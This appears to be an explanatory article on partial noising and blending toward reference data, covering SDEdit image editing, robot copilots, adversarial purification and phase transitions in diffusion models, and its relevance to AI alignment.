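# Partial noising and interpolation toward reference data as an alignment technique

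## What it means to blend a model's output with reference data

Blending with reference data is a way to correct the output of a machine-learning system, or of a person working with one, by moving it part of the way toward examples of better output. Researchers have done this with images, text and robot commands, and more recently with the numbers inside a language model. It is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because it needs examples of good behaviour but not a formal definition of it.

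A person steering a simulated spacecraft down to a landing pad with a joystick pushes too hard to the left, and the craft starts to tip. A copilot program has learned from recordings of skilled pilots in similar positions, who also went left but more gently. The copilot sends the engines a command between the person's and the skilled pilots', so the craft stays upright and still heads left, toward the pad the person had in mind.

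In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a copilot of this kind for simulated spacecraft and for a robot arm that people steered with a two-joystick controller. The copilot works from the current situation, the person's command and what it learned from the recordings, without being given the person's goal. The "skilled pilots" in the spacecraft tasks were programs trained by trial and error, and the team kept only their successful flights. A follow-up, *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025), took its demonstrations of a real peg-insertion task from two experienced human operators, who recorded 180 in about an hour.

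The recordings are the *reference data*, the examples the method pulls toward. A model trained on them learns a *reference distribution*, the spread of outputs that the examples make likely. For example, in a given position, gentle left thrust might be common and full left thrust very rare. The person's command is the *starting sample*, and the *blending strength* sets how far the result moves from it toward the reference distribution. This creates a tradeoff between *fidelity*, which is how much of the starting sample survives in the result, and *conformity*, which is how likely the result is under the reference distribution. Conformity is easy to mistake for quality, but a result can also conform to bad references.

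The copilot gets from one command to the other by *partial noising*: it adds a limited amount of random noise to the command, then has a trained model, the *denoiser*, take the noise out again. After k steps of noise the command $x_0$ has become

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as k grows. The full course has 50 steps in this system, and the blending strength is the fraction of them that the copilot uses. At 0.4, the setting for the spacecraft, it adds 20 steps' worth of noise and removes it in 20 steps. At 0 the command passes through untouched. At 1 almost nothing of it is left, and the result is in effect a fresh draw from the reference distribution.

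A denoiser moves the person's command toward a region where the examples cluster. If the noise is small, this is usually a cluster near the original command. The result differs from a plain average, which can fall between clusters. If skilled pilots pass a rock on the left or on the right, for example, the average of their commands steers into the rock.

### Three places where blending can happen

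The copilot's denoiser is a diffusion model, a kind of generator best known for making images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that runs in the opposite direction. In a common form of training, a program adds a known amount of noise to an example, the network predicts that noise, and the program updates the network to reduce its error. After enough examples, the network can estimate which direction leads from a noisy input toward data like its training data. Ordinary generation starts from pure noise, whereas partial noising adds some noise to something a person or another model has already made and starts from there, so the blending happens in the output itself. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) used this method to turn rough sketches into realistic pictures.

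Given the text so far, most language models compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *DiffPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) takes this next-token distribution as its starting point. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One can blend the output of such models by combining their probabilities, rather than by blurring it as one would a picture. Suppose a model gives the word "obviously" a 60 percent chance of coming next, and a second model, trained on reference answers, gives it 10 percent. An even mix gives it 35 percent. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) points out that one can also interpolate between two models' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, and that an earlier method that mixes models during generation roughly doubles both the time and the memory required.

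Papers on alignment training often use "reference" in a different sense, with "reference model" meaning the model *before* alignment. *DeRaDiff* (2026), for example, mixes two image models at every denoising step. Its setting λ gives the reference model at 0 and the aligned model at 1. Values in between blend the two, and values above 1 extrapolate past the aligned model. The reference model is therefore the starting point that the blend moves away from, whereas the copilot's references are examples to move toward.

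Blending can also be applied to a network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Adding a *steering vector*, a fixed direction, to the activations strengthens a trait such as positive sentiment in the output. If the steering is too strong, the activations no longer resemble those the network normally computes, and the text can become repetitive. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose activations each have 4,096 entries. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations, then partly noised the steered activations and used the diffusion model to denoise them. This made the text more fluent at the same strength of steering.

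The researchers' references came from ordinary web pages, so the repair pulled activations toward what is normal for the network rather than toward good behaviour. The same repair gave a better trade-off between steering strength and fluency when they steered a chat model toward an "evil" persona.

The three places can overlap. Some language models write by denoising a passage instead of choosing tokens one at a time, and *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) shifts activations in these models throughout the denoising.

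### Repairing an output, completing a reference

Partial noising has two forms that are easy to confuse because papers describe them in such similar words. *Output repair*, as in the copilot, adds noise to what a person or system produced and uses a denoiser trained on references to repair it. *Reference completion* adds noise to a reference example, and the model under study fills in what the noise destroyed.

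*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a common use of reference completion. Photographs for training an image classifier are often scarce, so researchers take a real one, add noise part of the way through the usual noising process, and have a pretrained image generator remove the noise to produce a new variant. The procedure comes from *SDEdit*, with a real photograph in place of the user's sketch.

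Starting from a reference instead of a model output reverses the effect of the noise setting. More noise brings a repaired output closer to the references, but it moves a completed reference further from them, toward what the model would have produced on its own. A reader can therefore learn very little from a reported strength of 0.7 without knowing which kind of input was noised.

With text, reference completion usually needs no noise. Researchers cut a reference answer short and the model continues it. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) describes an experiment in which student models, with no further training, continued a teacher model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The students did better with these prefixes than without them, even though the prefixes left out at least the last 512 tokens of each solution and so were unlikely to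 contain the final answer.

How much should one reveal? Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, worked this out for the case where a model goes on to train on the completed solutions. The model continues from the first t tokens of a correct reference, and if it fails, the reference itself takes the place of its attempt. Their ideal training data would be the correct solutions that the model writes unaided. The distance to that ideal, as a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), is

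$$\log\frac{p}{\pi(r)} \;-\; d_t S_t \;+\; (1-d_t)\log(1-d_t)$$

Here p is the model's chance of solving the problem alone, and π(r) is its chance of writing out the reference exactly. The quantity $d_t$ is the chance that the continuation is correct and differs from the reference, and $S_t$ is the negative log probability of the hidden part, which is large when the model is very unlikely to write that part. The leading term does not depend on t and the last one stays between about −0.37 and 0, so the effect of t comes almost entirely from the product $d_t S_t$. If the prefix contains almost the whole solution, $S_t$ is close to zero because hardly anything remains hidden. If the prefix is empty and the problem is hard, $d_t$ is close to zero. The best cut for a hard problem therefore lies between these extremes, and it moves as the model improves.

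With a method that learns where to cut, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 70.00 percent of problems across five mathematics benchmarks at least once in twelve attempts. This was the best result among the methods compared, though its average accuracy per attempt was slightly lower than that of the strongest competing method.

Flawed references cause harm in different ways in the two arrangements. In output repair, the denoiser is trained on all the references together, so their overall mix matters more than any single one. In one test by Yoneda and colleagues, half the demonstrations went to a goal on the left and half to a goal on the right. Near full strength, the copilot split its trips evenly between the two goals, although the pilot always wanted the left and no individual demonstration was at fault. The method also assumes that the demonstrations include whatever the pilot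 wants.

In reference completion, a flaw in the reference data is part of the particular example the model is finishing, and in text it appears there word for word. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a flawed opening affects the result, although its openings came from models' own attempts rather than outside references. On 131 mathematics questions, a small reasoning model scored 50.3 percent when starting from scratch, 38.3 percent when given the first 30 percent of a wrong solution, and 70.3 percent when given the first 30 percent of a correct one.

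Training the model to recover from bad openings reduced the loss they caused from 12.0 points to 6.5. It also reduced the gain from good openings from 20.0 points to 12.1. These results come from one small model on one kind of task, but the trade-off makes sense, because a model that has learned to rely less on its opening will sometimes make less use of a good one.

### How blending differs from other ways of steering

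Fine-tuning trains a model further on the reference data, which changes its weights. Blending can instead adjust each output separately without changing the weights of the model being corrected, so an operator can change the strength of the blending from one moment to the next. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025), a system that transfers control of driving between a human and a program, calls its strength setting a "continuous takeover knob". The two approaches overlap, though. Blending still requires training a denoiser, and Li and colleagues describe methods that first fine-tune the image generator on a few photographs, for example of one bird species, with some risk of overfitting to them. Wang and colleagues use blending to make training data, and once the prefix grows to the whole reference, their method is the same as fine-tuning on the reference.

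Reward optimisation relies on a score. In the standard recipe, which Chen and colleagues restate, a model learns to produce answers that people prefer, while a KL divergence penalty keeps it near the model it started from. The score is the weak point of this approach. Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) warn in *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* that fine-tuning an image generator on a reward can produce images that score highly and still miss what the user wanted. Their own method needs no training and applies the reward while the image forms, but a method that acts at run time counts as blending only if it pulls the output toward references.

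I don't think the copilot escapes the problem of writing down what is good just because its denoiser can be trained without a reward signal.

The team had already discarded the failed flights, which required judging what counted as success. Blending moves that judgement into the choice of references. *DiffPO* is an even more borderline case. It describes alignment as denoising a whole answer, but the noise is an analogy, because the "clean" answer in training is the one a reward model rates best among six candidates.

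An instruction in a prompt describes the desired result in words and needs no examples, which is a large practical advantage. Li and colleagues compare noising with an image editor that follows requests such as "add a giant red dragon". However, an instruction has no numerical setting for how far to go. Reference completion in text is similar to prompting because the truncated answer also enters the model as text, but that text is the beginning of the answer rather than a request for one.

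### A family of methods from separate fields

Blending is not a single established alignment method. Image editing, robotics, language-model decoding and the study of activations each arrived at a version of it and use their own terms. Meng and colleagues write of realism and faithfulness in image editing, where Yoneda and colleagues write of conformity and fidelity in robotics. Yoneda and colleagues report that they came up with partial noising independently of the image work. Success in one field is only weak evidence for the others, because thrust commands, probabilities and activations are quite different things to blend.

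How much this family of techniques matters for alignment depends on two questions. The first is whether it can change a system's behaviour and values. The midpoint between two thrust commands is at least meaningful, but it is far from clear what the midpoint between two answers to a moral question would be, or whether better-looking outputs would reflect any change in what the system aims at. The second is what happens when the reference data leaves out some of the people affected or records conduct that nobody should copy. A denoiser learns to reproduce its training data, and nothing in that procedure separates good examples from bad ones.

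## Partial noising of images

Meng and colleagues designed *SDEdit* for people who can sketch a picture but not paint one convincingly. A user paints a bedroom in a few flat strokes of colour, and a diffusion model trained on photographs of bedrooms turns the strokes into something that looks like a photograph. The model needs neither drawings paired with finished pictures nor retraining for the task. The mathematics is simple enough to work out by hand, so this case helps show what partial noising does to a starting sample and what it can guarantee.

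### From a rough painting to a photograph

The user first picks a number $t_0$ between 0 and 1, which sets the blending strength. The program then adds Gaussian noise to the painting:

$$x(t_0) = x_g + \sigma(t_0)\,z$$

The painting $x_g$ is a long list of colour values, z is a list of independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma(t_0)$ is the standard deviation of the noise at time $t_0$. Next the program runs the generation process backwards in time from $t_0$ to 0, in N steps of length $\Delta t = t_0/N$. Each step computes

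$$x(t-\Delta t) = x(t) + \epsilon^2\, s_\theta(x(t),t) + \epsilon\, z, \qquad \epsilon^2 = \sigma^2(t)-\sigma^2(t-\Delta t)$$

with a new random z every time. The term $s_\theta$ is the output of the trained network, whose weights are θ. It estimates the *score*, which is the direction in which a small change would most quickly make the picture more probable, compared with photographs that carry the same amount of noise. The middle term moves the picture in that direction. The last term puts back a little randomness, so one painting can produce many different photographs.

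For their bedroom pictures, Meng and colleagues used $t_0$ = 0.5 and 500 steps.

Two extensions give the user more control. The first is a mask that protects part of the picture. At every step, the program overwrites the protected region with the original plus the right amount of noise for that step. The noise shrinks to zero by the end, so the region finishes identical to the original. The second is to repeat the whole cycle of noising and denoising. Meng and colleagues found that one to three rounds worked reasonably well, and that more rounds produced more realistic pictures but required more computation.

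The effect of $t_0$ depends on the noise schedule, which sets how much noise is added at each time, so $t_0$ is not simply the fraction of the painting that disappears. The bedroom and church models scale down the painting's pixel values while adding noise, as the copilot did with joystick commands. Under their schedule, $t_0$ = 0.3 multiplies the painting by 0.63 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.78. At $t_0$ = 0.6, the multiplier is only 0.16 and the noise is 0.99. One of the face models adds noise without scaling the painting, and raising $t_0$ from 0.3 to 0.6 increases its noise 23-fold, from 0.23 to 5.3. Two systems with the same $t_0$ may therefore blend at very different strengths.

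The method is still used with models newer than those it was built on. *Extend3D* (2026), a system that generates town-sized 3D scenes, uses it to refine a rough initial structure. Its generator is a flow model, a close relative of the diffusion model, and the noising step becomes a weighted average, $(1-t_0)\,x_g + t_0\,z$.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose each "picture" is a single number, the reference distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the starting sample is 4. A draw from the reference distribution exceeds 4 only about once in 32,000 tries. We add noise with standard deviation s, then denoise with a perfect denoiser. Where does the sample end up?

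With noise of standard deviation σ on top, the reference distribution is still normal with mean 0, but its variance is now 1 + σ². Its score at the point x is −x/(1 + σ²), so every denoising step moves the sample toward 0 by an amount proportional to its distance from 0. Multiplying together the effects of all the small steps from σ = s down to σ = 0 gives an expected result of

$$\frac{4}{1+s^2} = w\cdot 4 + (1-w)\cdot 0, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

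The right-hand side is a weighted average of the starting sample and the reference mean, so in this case partial noising is interpolation toward the reference mean. The noise level sets the weight.

| Noise s | Weight w on the starting sample | Expected result | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.99 |

Individual results vary around these averages. The final value has the same distribution as $4w + \sqrt{1-w^2}\,\xi$, where ξ is a fresh draw from the reference distribution. At s = 3 the result is almost entirely the fresh draw, with a small contribution from the original 4. Repeating the cycle multiplies the weights, so three rounds at s = 1 reduce the expected value from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5.

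A picture has many thousands of dimensions, and the reference photographs vary much more in some than in others. If the reference variance in some direction is v, the weight on the starting sample in that direction becomes v/(v + s²). When s = 1, a feature with variance 100 keeps 99 percent of its departure from the average, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 1 percent. Photographs differ much more in their broad layout of light and dark than in their finest grain. This is roughly why a painted bedroom keeps its bed and window where the user put them but loses its flat, unnatural brushwork.

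*Multi-Resolution Flow Matching* (2026) applies the same idea in a method for faster image generation, where partial noising corrects the fine detail of an enlarged picture. The paper uses the level at which noise and signal have equal power as a natural reference point. In the formula above, this is s² = v, where the weight is one half. The calculated minimum noise level for the finest details is about 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. The working range is 0.1 to 0.15, because much more noise would erase details that were already correct.

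Real photographs form clusters rather than following a normal distribution. Near the boundary between two clusters, a little more noise can abruptly change what kind of thing the picture shows. The straight-line interpolation in the example is best read as describing changes within one cluster.

### What the experiments measured

To measure the tradeoff between realism and faithfulness, Meng and colleagues needed many paintings, so they simulated them using photographs of churches from LSUN, a large collection sorted by type of scene. They blurred away the detail, reduced each photograph to six colours, and ran *SDEdit* on the results at eleven values of $t_0$ from 0.01 to 1.

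Meng and colleagues measured realism with the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the features of generated pictures with those of real photographs and is lower when the two sets are more alike. They measured faithfulness by the squared distance between the colour values of the painting and the result. As $t_0$ rose, the pictures became more realistic and less faithful. The useful range of $t_0$ in this example was 0.3 to 0.6, which they found also suited reasonable paintings in general. A blank white canvas needs more noise because it is so far from any photograph.

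SDEdit suggests finding $t_0$ by trial. The user looks at a picture produced with a middling $t_0$ and says whether it should be more realistic or more faithful, and each answer halves the remaining range. For a large batch, SDEdit tunes $t_0$ on one randomly chosen picture and keeps that value for the rest. This works only if someone can look at a result and tell which of the two qualities it lacks, which is easy for a picture of a bedroom but much harder for advice on a subject the reader doesn't know.

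The main comparison tested *SDEdit* on bedroom paintings made by people, against methods built on generative adversarial networks (GANs), older image generators trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw pairs of pictures made from the same painting, one by *SDEdit* and one by a competing method. One group made 1,500 comparisons of realism. A different group, which also saw the painting, made 3,000 comparisons, choosing the better picture overall based on realism, sharpness and similarity to the painting.

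| Competing method | Judged *SDEdit* more realistic | Preferred *SDEdit* overall | Competitor's distance from the painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 98.09% | 91.72% | 68.12 |
| In-domain GAN, with extra optimisation | 97.87% | 89.51% | 57.11 |
| In-domain GAN, encoder only | 94.96% | 89.48% | 101.18 |
| e4e | 80.34% | 75.43% | 53.76 |

*SDEdit*'s distance from the painting was 32.55, the smallest of any method. The two figures in the top row are shares of head-to-head choices, in which 50 percent would be a tie, although the paper's summary gives them as the amounts by which the method "outperforms" its rivals. They also come from the comparison with the competitor that did worst with the workers. The margins against e4e, the strongest competitor, are smaller but still large.

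A second study, on faces, shows the difference between realism and overall preference more clearly. Users pasted patches such as hair or glasses from one portrait onto another, and each method had to blend them in. Workers found *SDEdit*'s picture more realistic than e4e's in only 43.67 percent of comparisons but preferred it overall in 66 percent, presumably because it stayed much closer to what the user had asked for (a distance of 21.70, against 53.90 for e4e).

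Distance between colour values is a crude measure of what a user cares about. In another test, Meng and colleagues reduced 6,000 portraits to simulated paintings, turned these back into faces and ran a commercial face-recognition service on the results. The perceived gender matched in 81 percent of cases, glasses in 92 percent and black hair in 75 percent, all better than the GAN methods. But nearly one face in five received a different gender label or was not recognisable as a face, and the denoiser fills in missing details with whatever is common in its reference photographs.

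Conformity to reference data can also serve misaligned purposes, such as helping fake images evade detection. A detector that caught up to 93 percent of GAN-generated bedroom images caught fewer than 3 percent of those made with *SDEdit*.

### What the distance bound guarantees

Meng and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, their Proposition 1. Write $\hat{x}$ for the finished picture, d for the number of colour values in it, and C for an upper limit on the squared length of the network's score. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

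$$\|x_g-\hat{x}\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2(t_0)\left(C\,\sigma^2(t_0) + d + 2\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\delta)} + 2\log(1/\delta)\right)$$

The left side is the squared distance between the painting and the result. The first term in the brackets accounts for how much the network can change the picture, and the others account for the random noise. With little noise the result must stay close to the painting, and the distance allowed grows with $t_0$.

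The permitted distance also grows with d, which is 196,608 for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. If each value lies between 0 and 1, the squared distance between any two such pictures is at most 196,608. The bound exceeds that figure once σ reaches 1, which happens in the face model at a $t_0$ of about 0.44. Meng and colleagues edited faces at 0.45, where the guarantee excludes no picture. Results in practice are far more faithful than the bound requires because of the structure of photographs.

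The proof also has a gap. It measures the distance from the painting after noise is first added, but the proposition is about the distance from the original painting. If the network's score is always zero, for example, the forward process adds noise and the reverse process adds an equal amount again, so the picture ends up at a squared distance of about 2dσ² from the original. With C = 0, the proposition's bound is only a little more than half of that. A later bound, in Nie, Guo and colleagues' *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), includes the noise from both processes.

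Even a corrected bound would not show whether the result is good, because the inequality limits how far the picture moves but not in which direction. It holds for any network with a bounded score, so a denoiser trained on ugly or misleading pictures satisfies it as well as one trained on good ones. At most, it gives a necessary condition for realism, since the method is unlikely to reach the nearest realistic picture if that picture lies beyond the permitted distance. An operator seeking assurance about a safety-critical system would need evidence about the references, which no bound of this kind provides.

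### Cleaning tampered images

The application closest to safety is a defence for image classifiers. An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier mislabels it. Nie and colleagues propose *DiffPure*, which adds noise to the tampered photograph up to a time t*, removes the noise with a denoiser trained on ordinary photographs, and passes the result to the classifier. The method doesn't require retraining the classifier or knowing what the attack was.

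Why should adding noise to a tampered picture help? Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean pictures after noising for a time t, and $q_t$ the distribution of tampered pictures after exactly the same treatment. Nie and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,g^2(t)\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|^2\,dx \;\le\; 0$$

where g(t) sets how fast noise enters and the two gradients are the scores of the two distributions. The integral is an average of squared differences, so it can't be negative. The KL divergence therefore keeps falling until the two distributions are identical. Put less formally, equal noise hides whatever distinguished the two groups of pictures.

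In the one-dimensional example, the clean values have mean 0 and the tampered values have mean 4, both with variance 1, so the KL divergence between them is 8. Adding noise with s = 1 doubles both variances and cuts the divergence to 4. Denoising leaves the clean mean at 0 and moves the tampered mean to 2, which reduces the divergence to 2.

Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this calculation in *Improved analysis for a proximal algorithm for sampling*. One round of noising and exact denoising divides the KL divergence from the reference distribution by at least (1 + αs²)², where α describes how tightly the reference distribution holds together. For the normal distribution in the example, α is 1 and the formula gives the same factor of 4. For a distribution with well-separated clusters, α can be tiny, and the formula then guarantees little reduction. Collections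 of photographs of different objects probably have such clusters.

The theorem shows that contraction occurs for any two distributions, so the noise that hides the tampering also hides the difference between cats and dogs. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Nie and colleagues found that as t* rose, accuracy on untampered pictures fell steadily, while accuracy on tampered ones rose and then fell. The best values of t* were between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) plots the paths of pictures through the process and shows that some tampering remained at t* = 0.2, while at 0.4 the content of the picture had begun to change.

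Nie and colleagues reported that, with t* = 0.1, the classifier correctly labelled 70.64 percent of tampered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 65.24 percent for the best earlier defence of the same classifier without extra training data. Accuracy was lower in later evaluations against stronger attacks, at 46.84 percent in Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and 45.83 percent in Li, Sun and colleagues' *ADBM* (2024).

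Li, Sun and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the contraction argument. At noise levels low enough to preserve the picture, the distributions of noised clean and noised tampered pictures still differ noticeably, and the denoiser has only learned to handle the clean one. They fine-tuned the denoiser on tampered pictures paired with their clean originals, so that it learned to recover the originals. This raised accuracy under attack by 4.4 percentage points on average and left accuracy on clean pictures about the same. However, the method loses some of its appeal because someone must now produce tampered examples for training.

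*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purification moved tampered pictures further from the clean originals, although it is usually described as restoring them. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Similarly, in the one-dimensional example, even a perfectly typical value of 0 comes back with a standard deviation of 0.6 after noise of s = 0.5. The finding is also consistent with the bound by Nie and colleagues, whose limit on the distance from the clean picture is smallest when t* is zero and there is no purification.

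Purification brought the tampered images as a group closer to the clean ones. But when Liu and Wei compared several versions of the method, the versions that brought them closest did not consistently protect the classifier best. This weakens the case for using conformity as a stand-in for correctness.

In their account, compression is what protects the classifier. If the random noise is held fixed, slightly different versions of a picture come out much more alike, with a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 shrinking to 0.24. A small tampering then usually becomes too small to change the label. More noise compresses more, and with fixed randomness, accuracy under attack rose from 0.1 percent after 10 steps of noise to 23.7 percent after 100 and 35.3 percent after 150. The 100-step figure is the one to compare with the results above. Most of the method's apparent protection came from the attacker's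 difficulty in predicting its random noise.

The compression is uneven, as the formula v/(v + s²) would suggest, although Liu and Wei find that real diffusion models depart from the predictions for a normal distribution. It is strong in directions where photographs hardly vary and weak where they vary a lot. A denoiser can therefore remove a faint pattern that no photograph would contain, but an alteration that looks like ordinary variation between photographs, such as a different expression on a face, will mostly survive.

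## Why the result changes suddenly as noise increases

In the one-dimensional example, more noise moved the result smoothly toward the reference mean, but the change is smooth only within one cluster of reference data. Between clusters it is sudden, because nothing sensible lies halfway between, for example, a leopard and a butterfly. Correcting one feature of an output while keeping the rest requires knowing which features disappear at which noise level.

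### What survives when the class changes

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied this with *forward-backward experiments*. They added noise to photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They stopped after t of the 1,000 steps needed to reach pure noise, then had a diffusion model remove the noise. The model worked without class labels, so the result could belong to a different class from the original.

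With little noise, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. Beyond a certain noise level, the class changed abruptly, but the new object kept parts of the original. The leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, a car became a sofa whose armrests were shaped like the headlights.

For 10,000 pictures, ten from each class, the team ran the original and the new picture through ConvNeXt, an image classifier. Its early layers respond to small local features, and its last layer gives a score for each class. At every layer they computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the early layers, similarity fell gradually from the lowest noise levels onward. The similarity of the class scores stayed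 high for longer, then dropped sharply at around 500 steps. After the drop, the early layers were the most similar instead.

The curves show the most common similarity among the pictures, not the average. If some pictures keep their class and others lose it, the most common value jumps when the second group outgrows the first, even if the share of changed pictures rises steadily. The jump is therefore better evidence that in-between outcomes are rare than that all pictures change class at the same noise level. *SDEdit*'s trade-off curve is smooth, but because it shows averages, the individual pictures could still have changed suddenly.

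The surviving ears and headlights are consistent with the formula v/(v + s²), even though it predicts that fine detail goes first and broad layout last. The formula describes geometry, such as the arrangement of light and dark. An object's class is a more abstract property that no single region of the picture contains, so a car can become a sofa while much of its outline remains.

### A tree with a threshold at its root

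Sclocchi and colleagues explain the threshold using artificial data generated by the Random Hierarchy Model. Each "picture" is a row of symbols generated from a single class label. A rule replaces the label with s symbols, further rules replace each of those with s new symbols, and so on for L levels. This produces a tree with the class at its root and the visible symbols as its leaves. In a real picture, a leopard would expand into parts such as a head and paws, and the head into eyes and ears. Each symbol has m possible expansions, drawn at random, and no two symbols have an expansion in common.

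Noise makes the leaves uncertain. Since the rules are fixed, one can calculate what a perfect denoiser would infer about every symbol in the tree. Suppose it gives the correct symbol a probability p at each position on one level, and therefore gives a whole group of s correct symbols the probability $q = p^s$. Averaged over the random rules, the probability of the correct symbol one level up is approximately

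$$p' = \frac{q + cf(1-q)}{q + f(1-q)}, \qquad f = \frac{m}{v^{\,s-1}}, \qquad c = \frac{m-1}{mv-1}$$

where v is the number of different symbols and f is the fraction of all possible strings of s symbols that the rules allow. The small correction c is the share of the other allowed strings that happen to stand for the same higher symbol. One of the paper's examples has 32 symbols, 8 expansions for each, pairs of symbols (s = 2) and ten levels, which makes f one quarter. Applying the formula repeatedly, from two slightly different noise levels at the leaves, gives these probabilities:

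| Levels above the leaves | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10 (the class) | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A difference of ten percentage points at the leaves determines whether the class is almost certain or can only be guessed at random from 32. The threshold is about 0.29.

The result changes suddenly because the rules allow errors to be corrected. If each symbol has a small probability δ of being wrong, a group of s symbols contains an error with probability about sδ. Only a fraction f of the wrong strings are legal, and the rest can be detected as errors. The probability of error one level up is therefore about sfδ, which in this example is half of δ. With heavy noise, too few neighbouring symbols are right for this correction to work, and uncertainty builds up instead. If sf is greater than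 1, even small errors grow at every level, and in a very deep tree any noise at all erases the class.

A leaf's probability declines smoothly because it doesn't go through this repetition. It depends largely on the noise at the leaf's own position and partly on the symbols around it. A leaf can also keep its value after the class is lost. The change at the root becomes sharper as the tree gets deeper, but it is a true phase transition only in an infinitely deep tree.

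Photographs don't come with a known tree, and trained denoisers are imperfect, so the model is at best a simplified description of what happens in ImageNet. The main evidence for it is that it reproduces the crossing of the curves. Simpler models, in which the data form separate clusters without a hierarchy, also produce a sudden change of class, but Sclocchi and colleagues show that these models don't reproduce the details that survive it.

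### Blocks of change in text

The tree model also predicts that changes near the threshold should come in large blocks, because when a symbol high in the tree changes, all the leaves below it tend to change together. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, looked for such blocks in text and images.

The text experiment used 300 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText2 and a diffusion language model whose noise consists of blanking out tokens. The model filled in the blanks, with 50 random patterns of blanks at each noise level. When few tokens were blanked out, isolated words changed. At about 60 percent, neighbouring words changed in clusters, and changes were correlated over seven to eight tokens. This distance shrank again at higher noise levels. In the image experiment, which divided images into a grid of 49 patches,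 the blocks of patches that changed together were largest at 60 to 70 percent of the full noising time.

Neighbouring pixels and words resemble each other anyway, so correlated changes alone would be weak evidence of hierarchy. Calculations for random fields with long-range correlations but no hierarchy provide a comparison. In these fields, the blocks that change together keep growing until the noise is complete, with no peak at intermediate noise levels.

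The text experiment is decent evidence of hierarchy at the scale of a phrase, about seven or eight tokens, but it gives little information about topic, tone or honesty, which extend over whole passages. The passages also had no class labels, so the peak in correlation is only indirect evidence of a change of class, which can be seen directly in images. The researchers leave interpreting the blocks in terms of grammar and context to future work.

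*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) adds theory for data made of symbols. For data with two classes, it derives the point at which a sample's overall structure settles and confirms the prediction with trained models. It also analyses a second transition, after which generation starts to commit to individual training examples.

### Critical windows in diffusion and language models

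Sudden changes don't require Gaussian noise or a tree. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) develops a theory for any generator that reverses a gradual loss of information. For a language model that writes from left to right, "noising" an answer means removing tokens from its end, and "denoising" it means having the model write the rest again. A *critical window* is a narrow range of noise levels, or generation steps, in which one feature of the output becomes fixed.

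Suppose a model writes stories about black cats, other cats and dogs, and we start from one about a black cat. The main theorem applies to noise levels that meet two conditions, for some small number ε:

- Noised stories about black cats are almost indistinguishable from noised stories about cats in general. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is at most ε.
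- Noised stories about cats are still almost perfectly distinguishable from noised stories about dogs, with a distance of at least 1 − ε².

At these noise levels, the rewritten stories have nearly the same distribution as the model's cat stories in general. The distance between the two is at most

$$\epsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where W is the ratio of dog stories to cat stories. The story remains about a cat, but the cat's colour is open again. With less noise the colour would survive as well, and the critical window for colour lies between the two ranges.

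The theorem holds for distributions of any shape, provided that each noising step depends only on the current state, the noising procedure is the same for every kind of story, and the generator reverses that procedure exactly. The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the relevant distribution is the model's own outputs. This also makes the theorem less relevant to output repair, where the starting sample comes from a person or a different model.

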